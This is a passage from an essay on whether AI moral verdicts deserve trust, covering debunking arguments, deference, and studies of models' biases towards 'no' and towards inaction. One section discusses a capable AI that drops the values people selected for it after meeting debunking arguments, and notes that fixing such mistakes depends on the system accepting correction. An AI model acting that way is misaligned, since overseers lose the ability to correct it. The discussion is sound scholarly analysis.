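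The user seldom knows which source produced a particular verdict. Under Cosker-Rowland's rule, she loses her justification only if she has good reason to trace that verdict to a source that would have produced it whether or not it was true. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that models from different companies respond differently to the same dilemmas. Developers' choices therefore presumably affect some verdicts, but she can't tell from this which ones.

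A new source of error can cast doubt on only some of a model's moral judgments. If a rule makes a model condemn every lie, that is no reason to distrust its judgment about saving a drowning child. Doubt due to sycophancy is harder to limit because sycophancy can affect the answer to any question on which the user has revealed an opinion. Users can reduce that risk by not revealing their opinions.

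### The independence argument

The third argument is favourable to AI systems. A model has no children to favour and no body to protect, and it didn't evolve in a small group that competed with its neighbours. If human partiality comes from selection for reproductive success, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue, a system without that history might correct it.

There is some support for this. In an experiment that compared a model's moral evaluations with people's, the model's advantage in quality was larger for moral offences than for breaches of convention. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* suggests that the model's justifications may have been more impartial and nuanced. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, arguing that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, AI systems and humans have a decent chance of arriving at the same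 values, since these wouldn't depend on the nature of either.

A language model has no relatives and so no motive to favour them, but it can still learn to favour relatives as a moral rule. An orphan can learn from other people that family comes first, and a language model learns morality from people who have families. Even the model's impartiality may have an ordinary explanation, such as raters having preferred even-handed answers.

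*The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that even if there are objective moral facts, moral realism doesn't identify them or provide a method for deriving the correct values from data about human behaviour. Describing an impartial verdict as a correction also assumes that partiality is a mistake, which defenders of special duties to one's family deny.

Lacking a body might also be a disadvantage, because people know from experience what agony is like, whereas a model has only their descriptions. This is a problem for a utilitarian, who most needs independent confirmation that pain is bad. A system that had never learned from human moral opinion would provide strong evidence if it concluded that pain is bad. But that conclusion is roughly what we would expect from a model trained on human writing if the inheritance argument is right.

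Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, thinks it important that AI systems do philosophy in a human-like way, because they will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them. But the more closely a system's way of doing philosophy resembles ours, the more likely it is to share our errors. If it resembles ours very little, we may be unable to tell whether it has corrected an error or made a new one.

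The source of a moral judgment sometimes hardly matters, because the user can check the argument herself. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes Pensatura, a prototype AI system that records each argument's premises and a claim about how they support the conclusion. Critics can challenge the premises or that claim. Pensatura also uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to test arguments it has formalized.

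The same applies to simpler help. If a chatbot points out that a woman condemns using the pole but accepts using the trapdoor, she can confirm this by considering both cases, whatever led the chatbot to mention it. Once the argument reaches a premise that rests only on intuition, she has to rely on her own judgment again.

### What agreement and disagreement are worth

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much these arguments matter in practice. Suppose a woman starts with no idea whether some moral claim *p* is true, and then judges that it is. Her judgments of this kind are right 80% of the time, so her confidence in *p* is 0.8. She then asks a model whose verdicts are also right 80% of the time.

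If the model's judgment is independent and matches hers, her confidence should rise to (0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.94.

Now suppose the model copies the human verdict 90% of the time and judges independently the other 10%. If *p* is true, the chance that it agrees with her is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.8), or 0.98. If *p* is false, the chance is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.2), or 0.92. It would probably have agreed either way, so its agreement raises her confidence only to 0.81.

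A model that sometimes copies a person's moral verdict can disagree with her only when it has reached its verdict independently. Its disagreement, unlike its agreement, therefore counts as much as an independent judge's. Disagreement from either lowers her confidence to 0.5.

This changes if training can also produce disagreement. Suppose the model copies the human verdict 80% of the time, follows a training rule that makes it answer "not *p*" 10% of the time, and judges independently in the remaining 10%. The probability that it disagrees is now 0.12 if *p* is true and 0.18 if *p* is false. Her confidence falls only to about 0.73, because the rule alone may explain the disagreement.

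| How the model reaches its verdict | Her confidence in *p* if it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Copies the human verdict 90% of the time | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Copies 80% of the time; a rule fixes "not *p*" 10% of the time | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The same figures show how strong the inheritance argument is. Suppose she learns that the human judgment is off track, no more reliable than a coin toss, so her confidence returns to 0.5. Agreement from an independent model that is still right 80% of the time would restore it to 0.8, but agreement from the model that copies 90% of the time would raise it only to 0.52. Asking several more models won't help much if they all learned from the same kind of text.

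The calculation assumes that the model copies the verdict she holds. If her view is unusual, the model's verdict may differ from hers just because the model copies what most people think. The difference then adds little to what she already knew about popular opinion.

She also has no way to measure the 80%. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar note in *Beyond Verdicts* that most tests score models against a supposed moral "ground truth". Somebody has to choose that ground truth, and their intuitions may be among those the debunker suspects.

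### Whether to defer

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to weigh a superior judge's opinion against one's own. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers a version of this view that he calls AI preemptionism. On this view, when a system is a recognised authority on a subject, its output should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. The main argument is that if the system has a better track record than the user, mixing in her own opinion would seem only to lower her accuracy.

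Lange instead defends a total evidence view, on which the user adds the output as one more reason to those she already has. (Thomas Kelly's view of the same name concerns evidence about one's own reliability.) Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, the woman is right 80% of the time, and they judge independently. Under preemptionism, her confidence in *p* should be 0.9 if the model says *p* and 0.1 if it says not-*p*, whatever she thought before. If she thought *p* was true and counts both judgments, her confidence should instead be 0.97 or 0.31, respectively. Replacing her opinion with the model's discards information, though less if the model had already copied her opinion.

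On Lange's account, a user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

1. The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise she should defer. Lange takes his examples from medicine and finance, where a biopsy or a market price eventually shows who was right. Nothing comparable shows who was right about the footbridge, so there is little evidence to support the track-record argument. The first condition would therefore normally be enough to rule out deference on moral questions. Debunking arguments supply evidence of the second kind, and disagreement between models may supply the third.

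A model's verdict might be too poorly tested to justify deferring to it on a moral question but still deserve some weight. Lange's list of conditions doesn't specify how much, but the calculation shows roughly what the weight depends on.

People do discount moral judgments from AI systems, but crudely. In the experiments reported in *A moral Turing test*, participants were less likely to agree with a judgment if they believed an AI system had produced it, regardless of its actual source. They could not reliably identify the source, getting it right less than 75% of the time, and in particularly challenging scenarios they favoured the AI system's justifications. People who discount a judgment only because of its label treat all AI judgments the same, including those unlikely to have come from a suspect intuition or training rule.

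### Which values to give an AI system

Debunking also bears on what developers should put into an AI system. Dale and Saad's working paper *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Global Priorities Institute, Oxford, 2024) connects debunking with the alignment problem, the problem of ensuring that AI systems act on appropriate values.

Global debunking threatens to make this problem insoluble. If human values are "deeply, universally, and irremediably mistaken", nobody can make even a reasonable guess about which values to choose. A developer who told the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, would still be relying on a moral judgment in choosing that instruction, and the argument applies to that judgment too. Dale and Saad say that such sweeping arguments are arguably the least plausible debunking arguments, because rejecting the argument may be more reasonable than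 overhauling most of one's beliefs.

Partial debunking leaves gaps in the moral views that developers can justify. For example, if an argument discredits the belief that human beings matter more than other creatures, developers may no longer have a justified view about how people's interests compare with those of AI systems. They could correct the belief, rely on values that the argument doesn't undermine, or use the system only where the discredited belief makes no difference. They could also look for a principle about acting under moral uncertainty that has not been debunked.

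Doubts about the sources of human moral judgments still matter if developers aim at human preferences rather than moral truth. People may want a system to take the best evidence into account, including evidence about where their values came from. And a procedure that combines preferences must include some and leave out others. Dale and Saad imagine a case in which people exclude the preferences of digital minds because of a bias that reflects which partners their ancestors could cooperate with. Debunking that bias would undermine the decision to exclude them.

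A capable system may also encounter debunking arguments on its own and change its values in response, and doubt could then spread in ways nobody intended. Jaquet has argued that speciesism comes from people's tribal tendencies. If developers trained a system to accept this argument, it might also discard warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family, because these have tribal origins too. It could even apply the new-source argument to itself and conclude that it has no reason to keep values that imperfectly rational people selected for it.

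Dale and Saad therefore want systems to err on the side of changing their values too little. A wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, whereas a dangerous system wouldn't become safe just by responding correctly. But a system that is slow to give up debunked values will go on acting on them. If speciesism is a mistake, much of the resulting harm would fall on animals. Dale and Saad reply that people can correct most mistakes later, as a child can outgrow bad goals provided they don't ruin her whole future. That depends on the system letting people correct it, which Dale and Saad admit may be hard to ensure.

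Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which may act only when agreement among its members is high. They describe a test with three copies of the model GPT-4, adjusted to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would give the copies made-up evidence that people's belief that premature death is bad evolved without regard to moral truth. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If killing required unanimity, the parliament would pass the test as long as one copy voted against it.

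The parliament protects people only to the extent that its members fail independently. If each member independently has a 10% chance of being misled by the evidence, all three will be misled in 0.1% of trials. If a common cause decides all three results in 90% of trials, and they are independent in the rest, all three will be misled in about 9%. Three copies of one model share almost all of their history, even if they talk differently. Dale and Saad also mention varying the members' architecture and training data, which would probably make their failures more independent than giving each copy a different moral theory to defend.

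## Testing which AI moral judgments have a suspect source

Researchers can test where a language model's moral verdicts come from by comparing differently trained versions of the model and by giving it the same dilemma thousands of times with one detail changed. A debunker who suspects some of the verdicts can use these experiments to look for evidence of what produces them and which other verdicts share that source.

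### A bias towards "no" and towards doing nothing

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of how language models tend to contradict themselves. In the example, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The models tend to answer "no" when asked whether you leave the meeting to help, and also when asked whether you stay in it.

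*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. In the first experiment, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and their preference for inaction was stronger than people's. Two more experiments, with 474 and 491 people, found the same preference, and also found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", whatever "no" meant in the question. The second of these used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

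404 Media reports that on the Reddit dilemmas, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. In questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate that does a lot of good, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or carrying on. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on. A researcher who tested only cases where the altruistic option meant carrying on would have concluded that the models almost always put others first.

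Cheung and colleagues then looked for the stage of training that caused the biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes their comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The first was trained only to predict text. The second was also fine-tuned, or trained further, to behave like a chatbot. The third, Centaur, was instead fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no".

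This is evidence for the new-source argument, that training gives AI moral judgments causes that human intuitions lack. People also have some bias towards inaction, but the models probably didn't just inherit theirs from human writing, because the version trained only on text didn't show it. Centaur's results suggest that the cause is fine-tuning for chatbot use rather than fine-tuning in general. Maier told Dolan that developers had induced the biases by training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour.

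The evidence comes from only one family of models. A model trained only to continue text may also answer questions so haphazardly that a bias is hard to detect. Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases likely arise from fine-tuning.

### Whether the biases are mistakes

A debunker also has to show that what influenced the verdict is morally irrelevant. This is easy for the bias towards "no", because no moral theory implies that an act becomes wrong when someone asks "do you approve?" and permissible when someone asks "do you oppose?". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A/B answers with "yes" and "no" increased the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

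The bias towards inaction is more controversial, because many deontologists think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. A model that had learned this view might recommend inaction quite consistently. But according to Dolan, the models in Cheung's study were biased towards inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. A rule against doing harm can't explain that. The debunker therefore has a good argument against a *general* preference for inaction, though she hasn't shown that every verdict against acting is mistaken.

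*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates the two more carefully. In one of its dilemmas, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is lying in the road in pain. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely waits for your word. Will you have your friend kill the deer? In the reversed version, the friend will kill it unless you stop him. Will you stop him? A model that answers "no" both times has chosen inaction regardless of the outcome, since the deer is left to suffer in the first case and dies in the second.

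They tested eight models on 218 such pairs. To find difficult dilemmas, they had a model answer 657 pairs from the standpoints of five moral theories and kept those where at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On average, the models answered "no" to both versions in about 30% of the chosen pairs, compared with about 12% of the pairs left out.

Suppose someone asks a model one randomly chosen version of a dilemma and gets a "no". We can use their figures to work out how likely it is that the model would also have said "no" with the default reversed. The table shows this probability for both "no" and "yes" answers.

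| Model | A "no" would stay "no" | A "yes" would stay "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 71% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 21% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | 39% |

When GPT-4o mini advises against acting in a difficult dilemma, the advice deserves little weight until someone has reversed the default and asked again. Its advice to act is much safer to trust, because a bias towards inaction can't explain it. The opposite holds for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose advice to act is the kind that needs checking. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model answered "no" to both versions of 49% of the pairs, compared with only 11% for its 70-billion-parameter model.

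In the footbridge case, not pushing the stranger means doing nothing, so a model's objection to pushing might come from its bias towards inaction as well as from the alarm that people express in their writing. If the model approves of throwing the switch, it does so despite this bias. Its judgment that five deaths are worse than one is not about whether to act, so this bias gives no reason to doubt it.

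### Newer models and the form of the answer

Most of these models are now old. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using twenty moral dilemmas. A model may answer "no" because of the word itself, the position of that option, or the verdict the word expresses. Huang separated these influences by independently varying the question, the order of the options and their labels. Every model was subject to at least one of them.

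Huang measures each bias on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a total bias of 0.91, with 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last, but it had no clear preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no bias on ordinary yes-or-no questions. When the answers had neutral labels such as A and B, however, it had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever answer endorsed the proposal it was asked about. A test that only swapped "approve" and "oppose" would have ranked Sonnet among the worst models and Luna among the best.

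So the 2025 finding doesn't automatically apply to current models. Someone who routinely discounted every "no" would correct Luna in the wrong direction. Letting a model reason at length usually helped, but only partly. It reduced Sonnet 4.5's total by 0.70 and Luna's pull towards endorsement from 0.42 to 0.22.

Two of Huang's results limit how far the doubt spreads. First, the influences almost disappeared on dilemmas where a model's own ratings clearly favoured one course, and were largest where the ratings were nearly tied. Second, models did much better when they could state a decision in their own words. They chose a course in 97.5% of about 23,000 such answers, and two other models that classified these answers agreed with each other 99.3% of the time. The decisions also matched the models' ratings of the two courses well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Asking for a bare "yes"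 or "no" therefore seems to create much of the problem.

### Which changes of wording should matter

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and rewrote each in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 then judged who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. This is no more than we would expect by chance, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models were given the same text again. Changing the point of view, for instance from "I" to "the main person", changed 24.3%. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the most likely to change.

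The researchers also added remarks such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", and the models blamed the narrator more. This wasn't obviously a mistake, because other people's opinions are some evidence of how the narrator behaved. An admission that it wasn't the first time is even more relevant. These results therefore support a debunker less than the changes in point of view do. But even a change in point of view might be evidence, since a story in the third person might suggest a more neutral witness.

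Another part of the study avoids this difficulty. The researchers kept the story the same but varied whether the model explained itself before giving its verdict, where its instructions appeared, and whether it received instructions at all. None of these changes can affect who behaved badly. But when the model had to choose from a fixed set of verdicts, its verdicts matched across arrangements only 67.6% of the time, and 35.7% were the same under all three arrangements. Some of that disagreement probably comes from sorting free answers into five categories, which human annotators also found hard. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers.

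### Training a model to be consistent

If inconsistency reveals a suspect source, developers might try to train the inconsistency away. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested whether a model that learned to argue better would also judge better. It used 156 dilemmas from classic novels, and a logic program checked that in each one either duty could be fulfilled alone, but not both. A small model, Gemma 4, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from each of five standpoints, and training rewarded the kind of argument that won when the model compared them in pairs.

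After training, the order of the options affected the model's verdicts less. On difficult dilemmas from another collection, reversing the order changed 6.6% of verdicts, down from 14.3% before training. The model also gave less roundabout advice. But in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before, it still sided with the narrator regardless of which party told the story. It accepted users' questionable framing slightly more often, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

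The training seems to have changed the model's style more than its judgment. Of the style features the researchers measured, the reward most strongly favoured words like "must" and "should". A model's resistance to one irrelevant influence is therefore weak evidence that it resists others, especially if developers have trained it to pass a test for that influence.

The result comes from one small model, and a larger one might learn more from the same training. It still shows why a developer should test moral training on dilemmas and faults that the training didn't cover.

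### Evidence that models reason well

Models do much better when researchers ask them what matters in a dilemma instead of asking for a verdict. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a test for which professional philosophers listed the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Models' essays had covered only about 60% to 75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison unfair, since nobody tries to mention everything in an essay, so they asked the models to write lists too. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points.

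The models also listed points the philosophers had missed. In 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the human side, points found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' by 2.26 to 1. 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the test's rule that criteria should be general. When Zhu and Lazar had them rewritten, the models' original essays scored 18.4 points higher on average.

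This is good evidence that models can recognise moral considerations, but it is less clear what it implies about their verdicts. Even a model with 3 billion parameters covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points, so listing such points may require little more than familiarity with how people discuss dilemmas. A model might also know every relevant consideration and still answer "no" because of the word itself. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge the sceptical findings, including a study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional details shifted models' judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. This suggests that difficult verdicts are not the only fragile ones.

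Kilov and colleagues found something similar with a different method. They collected answers to twelve published dilemmas from six models and from ordinary people, and kept the best human answer to each. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs without being told which came from a model. They judged how well each answer identified what mattered, weighed it, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and noticed missing information. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of these, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of them. Its advantage was modest, and was largest at identifying what mattered, where raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

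In a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new dilemmas and hid the important facts among irrelevant ones. Several models were now significantly worse than people at finding the important facts. Published dilemmas come with those facts already picked out. People who ask a chatbot for advice also do some of this selection when they decide what to mention, so a model's good performance may depend on how well they have described their problem.

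### What counts as a right answer

These studies use different standards of success, and so support different conclusions.

| Study | What counts as success | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Cheung, Lee, Huang and their colleagues | The same choice when only the wording or the default changes | That those changes don't determine the verdict |
| *Consistency Is Not Validity*, on fables | The moral usually attached to the fable | That the model can recognise a conventional moral |
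| Zhu and Lazar | Coverage of points on philosophers' lists | That the model knows what experts consider relevant |
| Kilov and colleagues | Other people's preference between two answers | That people find the model's reasoning better |

Snoswell and colleagues draw on a survey of 69 papers, 52 of which scored models' moral verdicts against a supposed ground truth, such as the answers of paid volunteers or experts. They object that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there may be no single correct answer to score against. Only ten of the papers tested whether a verdict was at least reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues recommend more tests of reasonableness and consistency. They are fairly optimistic about models' abilities, and think that models understand moral concepts far better than they behave morally.

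Agreement with experts is a poor test here because a debunker may doubt the experts too. Suppose a model agrees with philosophers on 90% of yes-or-no moral questions, and is as likely to copy their mistakes as their correct answers. If the philosophers are right 80% of the time, the model is right 74% of the time. If the philosophers' intuitions are no better than chance, the model's verdicts are no better either, however closely it agrees with them.

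But agreement with experts can show that a model lacks faults the experts don't share. A model whose answers depended heavily on the word "no" couldn't agree with philosophers on 90% of questions asked both ways. So expert agreement helps answer the new-source argument but does little to answer the inheritance argument.

How much it shows also depends on what the experts agree about. A utilitarian and a deontologist can agree that a good discussion of the footbridge case should mention that pushing the man uses him to stop the trolley, while disagreeing about whether this makes the push wrong. A list of considerations can therefore be a fair standard even when the verdict is disputed, which makes Zhu and Lazar's evidence stronger than a count of matching verdicts would be.

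### How far people defer

A biased verdict from an AI does more harm if people accept it without checking. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments on what makes AI moral advice persuasive in everyday choices between selfishness and altruism. In the first, participants read advice written by a language model and were told that it came from either a model or a human philosopher. They rated the human adviser as more trustworthy, but the advice changed their judgments equally under either label.

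In the second experiment, a real model first gave participants either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. Which kind they received made no difference to how much the model's later advice persuaded them. In the third, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made the recommendation less persuasive.

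Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a model one answer at a time, as long as the answer seems good enough. That would be a poor way to detect the biases Cheung's study found, since "don't get involved" rarely sounds absurd. A more charitable explanation of the third experiment may be that, in an everyday dilemma, a bare recommendation to be generous prompts people to think of the obvious reasons for themselves. Even so, they would have been wise to consider the model's earlier performance. The experiments didn't use systematically biased advice, and Maier told Dolan that how far such biases sway people is still an open question.

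### Checking a single verdict

Someone who wants to rely on a model's moral advice can run a small version of these tests herself. Suppose she asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague for exaggerating his expenses, and it advises her not to.

1. *Reword the question.* She should first repeat the same question in several new conversations, to see how much the answer varies by chance. Then she can change things that shouldn't matter. She can tell the story about somebody else, or ask whether it would be wrong *not* to report him. She should let the model answer in its own words and avoid hinting at what she thinks. If the advice keeps changing, she shouldn't give any one answer much weight.

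2. *Reverse the default.* She can describe a case in which her report will reach the company tomorrow unless she withdraws it, and ask whether to withdraw it. If the model advises against that too, it is recommending inaction, and its original advice gives her little reason to protect her colleague. She has to write out the reversed case, because Lee and colleagues found that telling models to imagine it made the bias worse on average. Asking them to state a moral principle before answering reduced it, although they then sometimes favoured action in both versions. She should also make sure the reversal hasn't introduced a relevant difference, such as having to lie about why she is withdrawing the report.

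3. *Compare models with different training.* She can put both versions to models from different companies. If they disagree, the way developers trained at least one of them may be responsible. If they agree, she learns less, because the models learned from much the same human writing. A researcher with access to a model's earlier versions can do better, by checking whether the verdict appeared only after fine-tuning, as in Cheung's comparison of the three Llamas.

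4. *Examine the reasons apart from the verdict.* In a new conversation, she can ask for the considerations on each side and tell the model not to recommend anything. Models are good at this, and she can judge each consideration for herself. Perhaps the list includes loyalty to colleagues, the cost to the company and the chance that he would stop if she spoke to him first. She can find out whether the last is likely. If loyalty moves her only as a gut feeling, she can ask whether a debunking argument applies to it, just as she would if the idea had been her own. Any reasons that survive can support a decision whatever produced the model's verdict. If none does, she has only the verdict itself, and the first three checks tell her how seriously to take it.
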